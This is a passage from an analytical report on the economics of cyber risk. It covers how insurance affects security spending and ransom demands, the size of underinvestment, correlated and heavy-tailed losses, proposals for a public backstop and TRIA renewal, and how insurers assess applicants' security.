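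Hofmann's single insurer, by contrast, brought protection up to the socially optimal level. In that model, firms had to buy insurance and a regulator limited the insurer's profit, so the insurer could not profit from making it worse to be uninsured. Massacci and colleagues' monopolist sells to firms that may refuse, and it keeps whatever they will pay. Requiring better security also makes it safer to be uninsured, which lowers the premium the monopolist can charge.

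In Khalili and colleagues' model, the insurer also cannot force firms to buy insurance, but it leads risk-neutral firms to the social optimum because it can punish one firm's refusal by requiring less protection from the other. In *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, one firm's refusal doesn't change the contracts of all the other firms.

If the number of attackers were fixed, the monopolist would require the level of protection that a risk-neutral firm would choose. It would have no reason to require less, because weaker security would not attract more attackers. A regulator could also fix the premium as a share of a firm's potential loss and let the insurer set the security requirements. Massacci and colleagues expect such an insurer to require too much security, because better security reduces its claims while the policyholder pays for it.

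### How insurance changes ransom demands

Insurance can also change how much an attacker takes. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment to release them, often threatening to publish stolen data as well. Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, models the demand as a single offer that the firm can accept or refuse. Refusing costs the firm b in lost business and other harm, and leaves the attacker with s from selling the data. A policy pays the firm M_r if it pays the ransom and M_b if it refuses. The highest ransom the firm will accept is

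r = b + M_r − M_b.

Suppose that refusing to pay a ransom would cost a firm $1 million and the attacker could sell the data for $200,000. An uninsured firm would pay up to $1 million. If a policy covered only $500,000 of ransom, the attacker could demand $1.5 million and collect all of the cover. If the policy also covered the full $1 million cost of refusing, the firm would pay no more than $500,000, because refusing would cost it nothing.

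If attackers can read the policy, the insurer does best by covering the full cost of refusing to pay and only $200,000 of ransom. The attacker then demands $200,000, just enough to make a deal as good as selling the data. Insurance cuts the ransom by four fifths, and the insurer never has to pay for a refusal. Firms share in the gain if the insurance market is competitive, but a monopolist insurer would keep it. Perdikakis cites evidence that the more sophisticated ransomware groups search a victim's network for its insurance policy.

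If attackers can't see the policy, they have to guess what it covers, and their guesses can be self-fulfilling. If they expect $600,000 of ransom cover, they demand $600,000, and an insurer that expects this demand will provide that much cover. Any ransom between $200,000 and $1 million can be an equilibrium. Even the highest of these is no more than an uninsured firm would pay if it could raise the money.

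Many firms could not raise the ransom in time. Suppose a firm will lose $1 million if it doesn't pay, but can find only $400,000 before the deadline. If insurance doesn't exist, an attacker can get at most $400,000 from it. With $600,000 of ransom cover, the firm can pay $600,000, so attackers demand more. An uninsured firm can't meet the higher demand and loses $1 million instead of $400,000. A monopoly insurer can therefore charge more for cover, and firms end up worse off than if nobody sold insurance.

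Perdikakis therefore recommends limiting ransom cover to what firms could pay without insurance, and ideally to what the attacker could earn without a deal. The second limit is hard to set because someone must estimate what the stolen data would sell for. Insurance that covers the cost of refusing to pay lowers ransoms, and the recommendation does not limit it.

The main model assumes that insured and uninsured firms are equally likely to suffer a breach. In one extension, attackers enter only if they expect to profit. If they can read a firm's insurance terms after breaking in, insurance lowers ransoms, so fewer attackers enter. The same reasoning suggests that if insurance raised ransoms, more attackers would enter, and uninsured firms would face more breaches as well as higher demands.

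### How large the shortfall could be

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modelled a risk-neutral firm that starts with a probability v of a breach that would cost it L. For two broad families of security technology, they found that the firm's optimal security spending is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the initial expected loss, v × L.

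The earlier example, in which every 14 dollars of spending halves the risk, shows where the number comes from. Without a neighbour, a firm in that example should spend

20 × ln(vL / 20).

The firm's optimal spending is highest as a share of the expected loss when that loss is about 54. The firm should then spend 20, or 37 per cent of the expected loss. At the original expected loss of 200, it should spend 46, or 23 per cent. If the expected loss is below 20, it should spend nothing.

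The 37 per cent limit holds whenever no additional dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. It can fail if security can only be bought as a single package. For example, a $90 system that eliminates an expected loss of $100 is worth buying, even though it costs 90 per cent of that loss.

In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou included losses to others and concluded that these raise the socially optimal investment by no more than 37 per cent of the expected external loss. The service provider's own expected loss of $100,000 a year would justify spending at most about $37,000. Its customers' expected loss of $1 million raises that limit by $368,000, to about $405,000. The $150,000 login system costs more than the provider's own loss would justify, but less than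 the limit that includes its customers' losses.

Including the external loss raises the upper limit on spending by 37 per cent of that loss, but the best amount to spend can rise by more. Suppose a firm in the earlier example has an expected loss of 20, and its breaches would cost others the same. The firm would spend nothing, while a planner would have it spend 14, which is 70 per cent of the external loss but still within 37 per cent of the combined loss of 40.

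The limit can also be well above the actual shortfall. For the two connected firms, the expected loss to a neighbour before any spending was about 100, which would allow up to 37 of extra spending, but the shortfall was only 8. The 2015 calculation also counts only the harm that protection prevents. If protection diverted attacks, one would have to subtract the losses it caused elsewhere.

Baksy and Caratelli estimate the shortfall for a whole economy, using a model in which firms enter, grow and close, and attackers choose what size of firm to target. They fitted the model to US data, including the share of staff who work in cybersecurity and the share of firms that are attacked. In the fitted model, cyber risk lowers national output by 1.76 per cent.

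Output is highest when the government pays 65 per cent of firms' security costs, financed by a tax on their revenue. This subsidy raises firms' security investment by about 11 per cent, to the level that maximises output. For the two connected firms, the planner spent about 17 per cent more than the firms chose to. Both gaps are modest, and the large subsidy needed to close the smaller one suggests that returns to security spending fall quickly in the model.

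The 11 per cent figure maximises output rather than people's welfare, and it allows for the damage done by the tax. It therefore does not measure the gap between private and socially optimal spending. A planner who could set security levels directly might choose a different amount.

Much of the model's case for underinvestment also comes from its assumptions. It assumes that every firm's productivity falls by about 1 per cent for each additional 1 per cent of firms under attack. Baksy and Caratelli chose this figure to match a study of NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack whose damage spread through supply chains. Attackers can move between size groups, but they are no less likely to approach a firm that spends more on security than a rival of the same size. The rivalry that causes overinvestment in Shim's model therefore cannot arise.

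The best subsidy depends on the threat. If attackers could mount attacks five times as powerful, small subsidies would barely affect output and large ones would lower it, because most of the money would go to the largest firms. If attackers became five times as effective at finding victims, the best subsidy would rise to 80 per cent. Compensating firms after an attack lowers output at every rate Baksy and Caratelli tried, because it weakens the incentive to invest in security beforehand.

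### Preventable breaches and low budgets

Even the right amount of security leaves some preventable breaches. In the example of two connected firms, each firm still has a 2 per cent chance of a breach at the planner's level. Both could halve that chance by spending another 14 each, but this would save each only about 10. Preventable breaches are often cited as evidence of underinvestment, but they do not by themselves show it. This applies even to the estimate that simple measures could have prevented more than 94 per cent of breaches in 2024.

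Looking only at breaches also leaves out what prevention would have cost the firms that had none. Suppose 1,000 firms could each buy a control for $1,000 a year. Ten of them each suffer a $50,000 breach that year, and the control would have stopped nine of the ten. Ninety per cent of the breaches were preventable, but buying the control for every firm would have cost $1 million and saved $450,000. The simple measures in the 2024 estimate may well cost less than they would save, but checking this requires their cost, including staff time, at every firm that should have adopted them.

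A low budget is just as hard to interpret. Baksy and Caratelli used worker profiles to show that larger firms employ a higher share of their staff in cybersecurity, and their model, in which each firm does what is best for itself, reproduces this pattern. Small firms offer attackers little reward, so they have less reason to spend. A small firm's low budget may therefore be a sensible response to a small risk, but it may also be a mistake or the result of ignoring harm to others.

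We also can't tell from a high security budget whether a firm is spending the right amount. The budget may still be too low for a firm like the service provider, or too high for a firm trying to divert attackers to a rival.

A better test would track other firms after one firm improves its security for reasons unrelated to the current threat, such as a new legal requirement. If breaches then fell among its customers and suppliers, that would suggest contagion and underinvestment. If breaches rose among similar firms that had not improved, that would suggest diversion. If a whole industry improved its security and attacks on firms outside it also fell, attackers would probably be giving up. Breaches at the firms that improved would fall in all three cases, so data on those firms alone cannot distinguish between them.

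## Losses that strike many firms at once, and the case for a public backstop

Contagion, diversion and attackers who give up change the number of breaches in an average year. An insurer must also plan for a very bad year, because it has to pay all its claims even if they arrive in the same week.

The earlier example had 1,000 insured firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million, and compared independent losses with a single flaw that struck every firm. Suppose instead that half of each firm's risk comes from ordinary, independent breaches, and half from a shared event that happens once in 100 years and strikes half the firms. Expected claims are still $10 million a year.

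European rules require insurers to hold enough money to pay claims in all but the worst year in 200. Claims in that year are about $19 million if every breach is independent and about $500 million with the shared event. The table converts both figures into capital and premiums, ignoring the insurer's running costs. The last two rows show how much cover a firm would buy if it were as cautious as the firms in the earlier examples.

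| | Independent breaches | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in the worst year in 200 | $19 million | $500 million |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $9 million | $490 million |
| Premium per firm if capital costs 3% a year | $10,270 | $24,700 |
| Premium per firm if capital costs 10% a year | $10,900 | $59,000 |
| Share of its loss a cautious firm insures, capital at 3% | 99% | 54% |
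| Share of its loss a cautious firm insures, capital at 10% | 96% | 9% |

Correlation alone can therefore shrink the market to a fraction of its size, even if firms and insurers agree on the average loss and neither side hides information. Selling more policies doesn't help much, because the shared event strikes half the firms however many there are. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 firms cuts the capital needed per firm from $9,000 to about $2,700 when losses are independent, but leaves it near $490,000 with the shared event.

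A rule based on the worst year in 200 can also miss a shared event completely. If an event struck all 1,000 firms once in 250 years, with average claims unchanged, the rule would require enough money for only about $15 million of claims. That is less than it would require if every breach were independent, even though the event would cost $1 billion.

### Correlation within one firm and across many

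Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguished correlation between the systems inside one firm from correlation between the firms in an insurer's portfolio. Correlation inside a firm affects that firm's demand for insurance, while correlation between firms affects what the insurer has to charge.

Suppose a cautious firm has ten servers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a failure that costs $100,000. Its average loss is $10,000 a year whether the servers fail independently or all at once. But it will pay at most about $11,100 a year for full insurance if they fail independently, and up to about $31,000 if they always fail together.

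If firms' losses are independent, an insurer whose capital costs 10 per cent can cover the firm whose servers fail together for $10,900. That is about $20,000 less than the firm would pay, which leaves room for running costs and profit. For the firm whose servers fail separately, the margin is only about $800. If half the risk is shared between firms, full cover for the firm whose servers fail together costs $59,000, nearly twice what it would pay.

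An insurance market therefore works best for risks that are highly correlated within a firm but only weakly correlated between firms. Böhme and Kataria give the example of insider attacks, in which a dishonest administrator can damage many of an employer's systems but has no access to those of other firms. Worm damage is highly correlated both within and between firms, so firms most want cover against the events that are most expensive for insurers to cover.

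Böhme and Kataria used simulations to find when an insurance market can exist, and estimated real correlations from attacks on honeynets (networks of decoy computers). Their companion paper, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), considers how technical, managerial and policy choices change correlation within firms and between them. For example, a firm that runs one program on every machine raises its internal correlation, and if its competitors choose the same program, correlation between firms rises too. Choosing a rarer program would let the firm's insurer hold less capital, but the firm would benefit only if the insurer knew which programs its policyholders ran and priced their policies accordingly.

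### How heavy the tails are

Single losses can also be extreme. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, studied three databases of cyber incidents since the early 2000s. The largest, from the data company Advisen, contained 111,253 incidents, but after cleaning only 5,789 had a known financial loss. The second supplied 2,123 cyber events that each cost more than $100,000, and the third covered 6,733 data breaches.

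They measured how quickly large losses become rarer as their size increases. In data of this kind, the chance of a loss above x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail index. If α is 0.8, a loss ten times as large is only about six times as rare. Each tenfold range of loss sizes therefore adds more to the average than the range below it, and the average is infinite. If α is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite.

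In most cases Eling and colleagues found both an infinite mean and an infinite variance. Although any real firm's loss is finite, this means the average of past losses is a poor guide, because one new incident can exceed all the earlier ones combined. Pooling such losses may not make them any safer to insure.

The number of malicious incidents grew exponentially over the two decades, but the overall distribution of loss sizes did not change significantly. The tail became heavier for malicious incidents, while for negligent ones it stayed the same or became lighter. Eling and colleagues found no strong sign that laws requiring firms to report breaches had biased the data. Their check may not settle whether firms are more likely to disclose the cost of a large loss than of a small one.

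An insurer can protect itself from one enormous claim by setting a policy limit, which leaves any loss above it with the firm. Limits work less well against accumulation risk. Even if each of the 1,000 firms in the example had a strict $1 million limit, the shared event would still cost $500 million.

### Whether capital limits supply

Eling, Kartasheva and Ning (2024), in *The supply of cyber risk insurance*, tested whether a shortage of capital limits how much cover insurers sell, using data that US insurers reported to the NAIC from 2015 to 2022. Cyber insurers relied unusually heavily on reinsurance from other companies in the same group, which suggests that outside capital was expensive.

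A tax reform in 2017 created a natural experiment by raising the cost of buying reinsurance from affiliated companies outside the United States, mainly in Bermuda, for reasons unrelated to cyber risk. At the insurers most exposed to the reform, the growth rate of cyber premiums fell by 14 per cent in 2018, 30 per cent in 2019 and 22 per cent in 2020, relative to other insurers. The same test showed no significant effect on other types of insurance.

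Prices also suggest that cyber losses are correlated, though less clearly. The median insurer of stand-alone cyber policies collected $2.29 in premiums for each dollar of claims and legal defence costs, compared with $1.09 in the broader class of liability insurance. The portfolio example predicts a high ratio when losses are correlated, but a run of lucky years would also produce one.

*The supply of cyber risk insurance* also found that outside reinsurance cost more for insurers with a larger share of cyber business, and that inexperience and poor information raised its price. A public backstop addresses only part of this problem. If reinsurers charge more because they can't tell careful insurers from careless ones, better information would also make capital cheaper, without exposing taxpayers to losses.

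### Shared dependence and simulated disasters

There is less direct evidence on how losses at different firms move together. Rustam Jamilov, Hélène Rey and Ahmed Tahoun measured cyber risk by analysing the language of quarterly earnings calls, in which managers answer investors' questions. Their data cover more than 14,000 listed firms in over 90 countries from 2003 to 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, the measure predicts attacks, and cyber risk affects share returns and profits and spreads from single firms to their sectors. They put the global cost at about $1 trillion a year, which they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

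The spread from firm to sector fits correlated risk, but it could have several causes. A breach may spread through suppliers, several firms may use the same vulnerable software, or investors may start asking about cyber risk after a competitor's breach. Only the first involves the kind of externality that makes firms underinvest.

Athey, Gandal and Moore (2025), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, ask why firms and governments do so little about a danger that few people dispute. They expect catastrophic failures and think advances in AI make attackers more capable. They argue that governments should shape markets through incentives, carefully designed regulation and digital public goods (security tools or information everyone can use), which would also help new security companies enter the market.

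Insurers depend on simulations to estimate how large a disaster could be. The *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), from the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, applied a commercial model to portfolios based on the policies that US insurers had reported for 2024. It simulated each of three hypothetical attacks 10,000 times.

| Simulated attack | Insurers | Annual cyber premiums | Average loss a year | Worst year in 20 | Worst year in 1,000 |
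|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware through an email provider | 23 small | $338 million | $20.5 million | $52 million | $1.7 billion |
| Mass cancellation of the certificates that identify websites | 13 larger | $2.66 billion | $118 million | None | $13.9 billion |
| Ransomware worm in a common operating system | 61 of all sizes | $4.17 billion | $239 million | None | $49.2 billion |

On average, losses from the worm would use less than 6 cents of each dollar of premium. The worst year in 100 would cost $3.3 billion, less than one year's premiums, but the worst year in 1,000 would cost almost twelve years' premiums. The capital an insurer needs therefore depends heavily on how rare a disaster it must be able to survive.

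The estimates for the most extreme losses are uncertain because, with 10,000 simulated years, the worst year in 1,000 depends on only about ten of them. The Federal Insurance Office also ignored reinsurance and policy exclusions, which would reduce what the insurers themselves would pay.

### What real shared events have cost

Real events have so far cost insurers much less. The estimates below use different methods, so they show only rough sizes.

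| Event | What failed | Reach | Estimated loss | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destructive worm spread through Ukrainian accounting software | Firms in more than 60 countries | $10 billion | About $3 billion |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Ransomware at a US medical payments company | 94% of US hospitals surveyed had financial losses | $3.1 billion for its owner alone | Unclear |
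| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion for the largest US firms | Up to $1.5 billion |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Fault in one cloud region | Thousands of firms | $500–650 million for US firms | $38–581 million |

The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya, and Property Claim Services, which compiles insurers' losses, estimated the insured part. Most of the insured losses fell on ordinary property policies, and some insurers refused to pay because they considered the attack an act of war. Parametrix, which models cloud failures, estimated the total losses from the CrowdStrike and Amazon incidents, and the modelling company CyberCube estimated the insured losses.

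The insured share of losses varied widely. WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread a month before NotPetya, infected about 300,000 computers in 150 countries. The Federal Insurance Office cites estimates that only $60 million of the $4 billion in losses was insured, or 1.5 per cent. The insured share for NotPetya was about 30 per cent, partly because property policies at the time often did not mention cyber attacks.

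Change Healthcare resembles the service provider in the earlier example. Its customers could not submit claims or receive payments while its systems were down, however good their own security was. A hospital could recover lost income from its insurer only if its policy included contingent business interruption coverage, which pays for losses caused by a failure at another company. Many cheaper policies leave this out.

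The Amazon outage lasted less than a day. Cyber policies commonly cover business interruption only after a waiting period of several hours, so a firm could lose a morning's sales and have no claim. For the same reason, insured losses might rise quickly if a similar outage lasted several days.

The Federal Insurance Office calls the CrowdStrike and cloud outages near misses. They show how many firms a single fault can reach, but also how quickly a large supplier can restore service when nobody is interfering. None of these events cost insurers much more than the $3.3 billion that the model estimates for worm losses in the worst year in 100. Estimates of much larger losses come only from models.

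### AI and flaws that many firms share

AI could make shared losses more frequent by helping attackers find flaws in widely used software. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told finance ministers that world finance faced no more urgent danger than the way frontier AI was changing cyber risk. *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Bailey linked the danger to finance's dependence on a few cloud and technology providers. In a Federal Reserve survey cited in the same article, half of the market participants named AI as a risk to US financial stability, up from 30 per cent six months earlier. The survey had only about 20 participants, so the rise is about four people. Participants' concerns about AI included share prices as well as cyber attacks.

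For an insurer, the number of firms that one flaw can reach matters more than how often such flaws appear. In the portfolio example with capital at 10 per cent, doubling the chance of the shared event would raise the premium from $59,000 to about $63,500. If the chance stayed the same but the event struck every firm instead of half, the premium would rise to about $113,500. AI that helps attackers exploit a flaw before most firms can install the fix would increase the number of firms struck. The same tools can help software makers find and repair flaws first, which would reduce that number.

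AI providers may also become a shared point of failure. If a widely used provider had an outage, every firm that had built its work around that provider's model would face something resembling the Amazon outage. Swiss Re and the London School of Economics examined the risks that 91 of the largest US companies disclosed to investors. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that 69 per cent named AI or other new technology as a risk in 2026, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Jón Daníelsson of the London School of Economics warned that institutions using similar models may react to a shock in the same way before anyone has time to intervene.

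Cryptography is another shared dependency. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer US standards were unaffected. Because they did not name the algorithms, an insurer cannot yet count how many of its policyholders depend on them. A firm can reduce its exposure by moving to the newer standards, but it may still have to use older methods to exchange data with suppliers and customers that have not moved.

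### The case for a public backstop

Swiss Re and the London School of Economics argue in a joint study that extreme accumulations of cyber losses "by definition" exceed what the private sector can carry. According to Hinton, they recommend combining public money, insurance and reinsurance, and capital-market instruments such as insurance-linked securities. Investors in these earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens.

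The words "by definition" do not specify how large a loss must be to count as too large. The insurance losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 came to about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office, and reinsurers reimbursed about two thirds of that. Private insurers were therefore able to pay a loss larger than the $49 billion in the simulated worm's worst year in 1,000. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies, which is better evidence for Swiss Re's case. Swiss Re also has a financial interest in a public layer, which could limit the losses on the reinsurance it sells.

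FDD (2025) told Congress that a federal programme would "lower the cost of capital, enabling insurers to write more policies". In a proposal to the Treasury a year later, it added that the government, unlike any private reinsurer, can pay a loss immediately and recover the money afterwards from the whole industry.

The portfolio example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above $100 million. The shared event then costs the insurer $180 million instead of $500 million, and the government's expected payment is $3.2 million a year. With private capital at 10 per cent, the results are:

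| Arrangement | Premium per firm | Share of its loss a cautious firm insures |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $59,000 | 9% |
| Backstop, with a fee equal to the expected payment | $27,300 | 49% |
| Free backstop | $24,100 | 55% |

Nearly all of the benefit remains if the government charges a fair fee. The premium falls because the government doesn't need to set aside capital in advance and can spread a rare loss over many years of taxes. But the calculation assumes that taxpayers need no compensation beyond the expected payment for bearing this risk. If they too should be compensated for a possible loss of $320 million, part of the apparent gain is a cost shifted from policyholders to taxpayers.

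FDD proposes that the programme start paying when losses across the industry pass a set level. Insurers would bear losses up to a certain amount and a share of those above it, and a cap would limit what the government could owe. The Treasury would recover its payments through a surcharge on insurance policies, and insurers that joined would have to share anonymised incident data. The programme would cover only risks that insurers already accept, so it would not pay for acts of war.

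### Where the proposals stand

The United States already has a backstop for terrorism, which Congress created in 2002 for three years and has renewed four times. It covers losses under some cyber policies, but only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism, which requires that the attackers intended to coerce civilians or influence the US government. A criminal attack for money wouldn't qualify, nor would an accident like the CrowdStrike update. The government has never certified an attack under the programme.

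Once total losses pass $200 million, the programme pays 80 per cent of each insurer's losses above a deductible. Payments by the programme and insurers combined are limited to $100 billion a year. The deductible is 20 per cent of the insurer's premiums across all the types of insurance the programme covers. An insurer with $10 billion of such premiums would bear the first $2 billion of losses itself, even if only $300 million of those premiums came from cyber policies.

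In 2026, the Federal Insurance Office asked insurers to estimate their losses from a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. The estimates totalled about $14.6 billion, of which nearly 90 per cent was cyber losses. If the Treasury certified the attack as terrorism, it would pay about $4.8 billion and later recover $1.40 for each dollar through surcharges on commercial policyholders. Without certification, the Treasury would pay nothing, and identifying the attackers well enough to decide whether to certify the attack could take a long time.

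Congress is renewing the federal terrorism insurance programme, which runs until the end of 2027, rather than creating a new one for cyber risk. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034 (Carrier Management, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 without opposition on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two versions differ on key thresholds, so the chambers still had to agree on a text (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

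The House bill would make certification faster, but it wouldn't change which attacks count as terrorism. The Treasury would have 30 days to announce that it was considering an event and another 90 to decide, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewal but described cyber risk as unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*).

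FDD had asked the Treasury to recommend a separate cyber programme in its June 2026 report, but the Treasury concluded that catastrophic cyber risk needed further evaluation. Some commenters, including the insurer AEGIS and BOMA, an association of building owners, supported a separate backstop. NAIC replied that the market was still developing and did not have the broad shortage of cover that followed the attacks of 2001. Falling premiums support NAIC's point about ordinary cover, but they are weak evidence of whether firms can buy enough cover for a disaster.

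Britain's state-backed terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, has covered physical damage from terrorist cyber attacks since 2018, but like the American programme it doesn't cover ordinary crime. In September 2025 the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover after a cyber attack stopped the company's production. Such rescues are an informal backstop. A firm that expects one pays no fee for it and has less reason to buy insurance or prepare for an attack.

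### Whether public cover weakens protection

The main objection to a formal backstop is moral hazard. If the government pays for the worst years, insurers gain less by requiring policyholders to prepare for them, and firms save less on premiums by improving their protection.

Suppose the insurer in the portfolio example could require its policyholders to keep some systems on different software, so that the shared event struck 400 firms instead of 500. Without a backstop, this would save the insurer $10.9 million a year, $1 million from lower expected claims and $9.9 million from lower capital costs. With the backstop described above, it would save only $2.2 million, so the insurer's financial incentive to impose the requirement would be about four fifths smaller.

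Most of that fall is justified, however, because preventing the disaster is worth less to everyone once the government can bear it more cheaply. The requirement would save the government $0.8 million in expected payments, so its total value is now $3.0 million. The insurer would be right to drop the requirement if it cost $5 million, but would also drop it at $2.5 million, when it would be worth having. The backstop does harm in cases like the second, and the harm would be larger if bearing the risk cost taxpayers more than the example assumes.

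Supporters reply that insurers would still bear part of every loss, but how the loss is divided makes a large difference. If the government paid 80 per cent of losses above $300 million instead of $100 million, premiums would rise from $27,300 to about $43,200, but the requirement would be worth no more to the insurer. Losses from the event would exceed the threshold with or without the requirement, so the insurer would still save only a fifth of the reduction in losses. Cutting the government's share from 80 to 50 per cent instead would raise premiums less, to about $39,200, and would make the requirement worth about $5.5 million to the insurer.

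A threshold preserves firms' incentive to guard against smaller losses. Ordinary breaches make up half of each firm's risk in the example, and the backstop would never pay for them. Measures that help mainly against ordinary breaches, such as stricter logins and staff training, would therefore keep nearly all their value. The objection is stronger for measures that help mainly in a disaster, such as spare systems from a different supplier. Many of these are self-insurance, meaning they reduce the size of a loss rather than its likelihood.

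A fee can correct the remaining distortion if it falls when an insurer's portfolio becomes safer. In the example, the government would lower the fee by $0.8 million when the insurer introduced the requirement, and the insurer would then take into account the requirement's full value of $3.0 million. A flat fee would pay for the programme but would not correct the distortion. The same is true of the surcharge that FDD prefers, because careful and careless policyholders would pay it alike. FDD prefers the surcharge because nobody yet has the data to set an accurate fee in advance. The data that insurers would have to share might eventually make such a fee possible.

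The government could also make certain security controls a condition of cover. This would help most with measures that protect other firms, since retaining some losses and paying a fair fee don't make an insurer count losses outside its own portfolio. But someone would have to check that firms used the controls, and the rules would need to leave firms a choice of products. The program that crashed in July 2024 was a security tool. If a condition of cover led every firm to install the same tool, each would be safer from ordinary attacks, but the next faulty update would strike them all.

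## What insurers can see, and whether insured firms take less care

The model of two connected firms supports subsidising protection if insurers can verify it and taxing premiums if they can't. Insurers today check some of firms' security practices, but far fewer of those practices affect the premium.

### What applicants report

Most insurers start by asking the applicant to fill in a questionnaire about itself. Insurers licensed by a US state must file their forms and price formulas with that state's regulator. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. The filings included 34 different questionnaires, which covered 118 topics in total, although the median questionnaire had only 26 questions.

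Of the 118 topics on the insurers' forms, 51 concerned policies and procedures and only 21 were technical. Almost every form covered past incidents, and many covered the sensitive data the firm held. Few covered its computers and networks, and only one covered how much it spent on security. An insurer could learn from forms like these what an attacker might steal, but not much about how hard it would be to break into the firm's systems.

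A truthful answer can still mislead an insurer. A firm may say "yes" when asked if it requires a second proof of identity for remote logins, even though it exempts one old system or a contractor. The answer may also be out of date within months. FDD adds that firms may overstate their security when nobody can reliably verify what they report.

Large firms often skip the application form. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters (the staff who decide whom to insure and on what terms) in the Lloyd's of London market. Brokers pressed the underwriters to assess larger clients in meetings instead, and some of the underwriters' questions went unanswered. One underwriter thought a firm could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on. An insurer that doesn't know those names can't tell how many of its policyholders rely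 on the same supplier.

Competition makes it harder for insurers to demand more of applicants. Woods and Moore describe a "race to the bottom", in which brokers send applicants to the insurers with the least demanding procedures. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they have little reason to negotiate a lower price in return for stricter security requirements.

### Scans, tests and monitoring

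An insurer can check part of a firm's security without asking the firm. Scanning software looks at the firm's internet-facing systems for open entry points, missing patches and signs of infection, and specialist companies turn the results into a score. One of them, SecurityScorecard, calculates that firms with its lowest grade are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as firms with its highest (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023, *Ahead of the Breach*).

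An outside scan can't show whether a firm's backups work or if it has a workable plan for a long outage, and it gives only a partial picture of how intruders get in. Pain and Romanosky reproduce figures from the insurer Coalition showing that intruders entered through a virtual private network, which connects remote staff to the firm's systems, in 45 per cent of ransomware claims in 2024, and through remote desktop software in another 18 per cent. A scan can find both kinds of entry point, and often a missing patch, but it may show nothing wrong if the intruder has an employee's password.

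Scores have other weaknesses. Woods and Moore warn that firms may focus on raising their scores rather than reducing their risk. Scoring companies also sometimes revise a firm's score after an incident, so a researcher who uses the revised scores will overestimate how well the original ones predicted breaches.

In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a firm's systems. The test shows whether an attacker could combine several small weaknesses to get in. Insurers that require one usually do so before the policy starts or at renewal. A thorough test is expensive for a small firm. The Swiss insurer Helvetia introduces its customers to a cheaper version, which they pay for themselves. Testers spend two days looking for a way in using only public information, and the customer gets only an overview.

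Insurers that check firms only once a year can miss important changes. Oyima-Antseleve found that, on average, firms' scores began to worsen about nine months before a breach, as patching slowed and hackers discussed the firms more. Some insurers now scan firms throughout the policy period and send warnings. In March 2024, for example, insurers told policyholders about a flaw in Citrix software and how to patch it.

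A warning informs a firm but doesn't lower its premium. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) points out that traditional policies can reward better security with a discount only when the insurer writes or renews them. Some insurers get around this by lowering the deductible of a policyholder that acts on their advice. This rewards security work the insurer can see, but the lower deductible also means the firm has less to lose if it neglects work that is hidden from the insurer.

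### Checking the answers after a breach

An insurer could save money by checking a firm's answers about its security only when the firm files a claim. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models how an applicant weighs the discount it would get by exaggerating its security against the chance of later punishment.

Suppose a firm can save $2,000 a year on its premium by claiming to have a control that it lacks. Each year it has a 5 per cent chance of a breach leading to a $200,000 claim, which the insurer will refuse to pay if an audit exposes the lie. If the insurer audits a fifth of all claims, lying costs the firm an average of $2,000 a year, which cancels the gain. The insurer then has to audit only about one policyholder in a hundred each year. But if the chance of a breach is 1 per cent, the insurer must audit every claim to cancel the gain.

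Insurers seldom carry out this threat. FDD reports that insurers have not used claims to enforce the controls that policyholders promised, perhaps because they fear losing customers or losing in court. The best-known exception is Columbia Casualty's dispute with Cottage Health System, which Woods and Moore describe as the first case of its kind. The insurer refused to pay because the hospital group had left factory settings in place and run software that no longer received patches, despite stating otherwise in its application.

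Stricter enforcement could also backfire. The payment card industry fines merchants that lose card data while breaking its security rules. Woods and Moore say that investigators have found violations after nearly every large theft, and that this has weakened merchants' incentive to comply. A firm gains little from being careful if it expects an audit to find some fault anyway.

### How much of this reaches the price

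In slides on the same filings, Romanosky and colleagues describe three ways of setting premiums. The simplest is a flat rate for small businesses. One insurer put the chance of a computer attack at 0.20 per cent and the average loss at $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It added a margin and charged every small business $153, whatever its size, industry or security.

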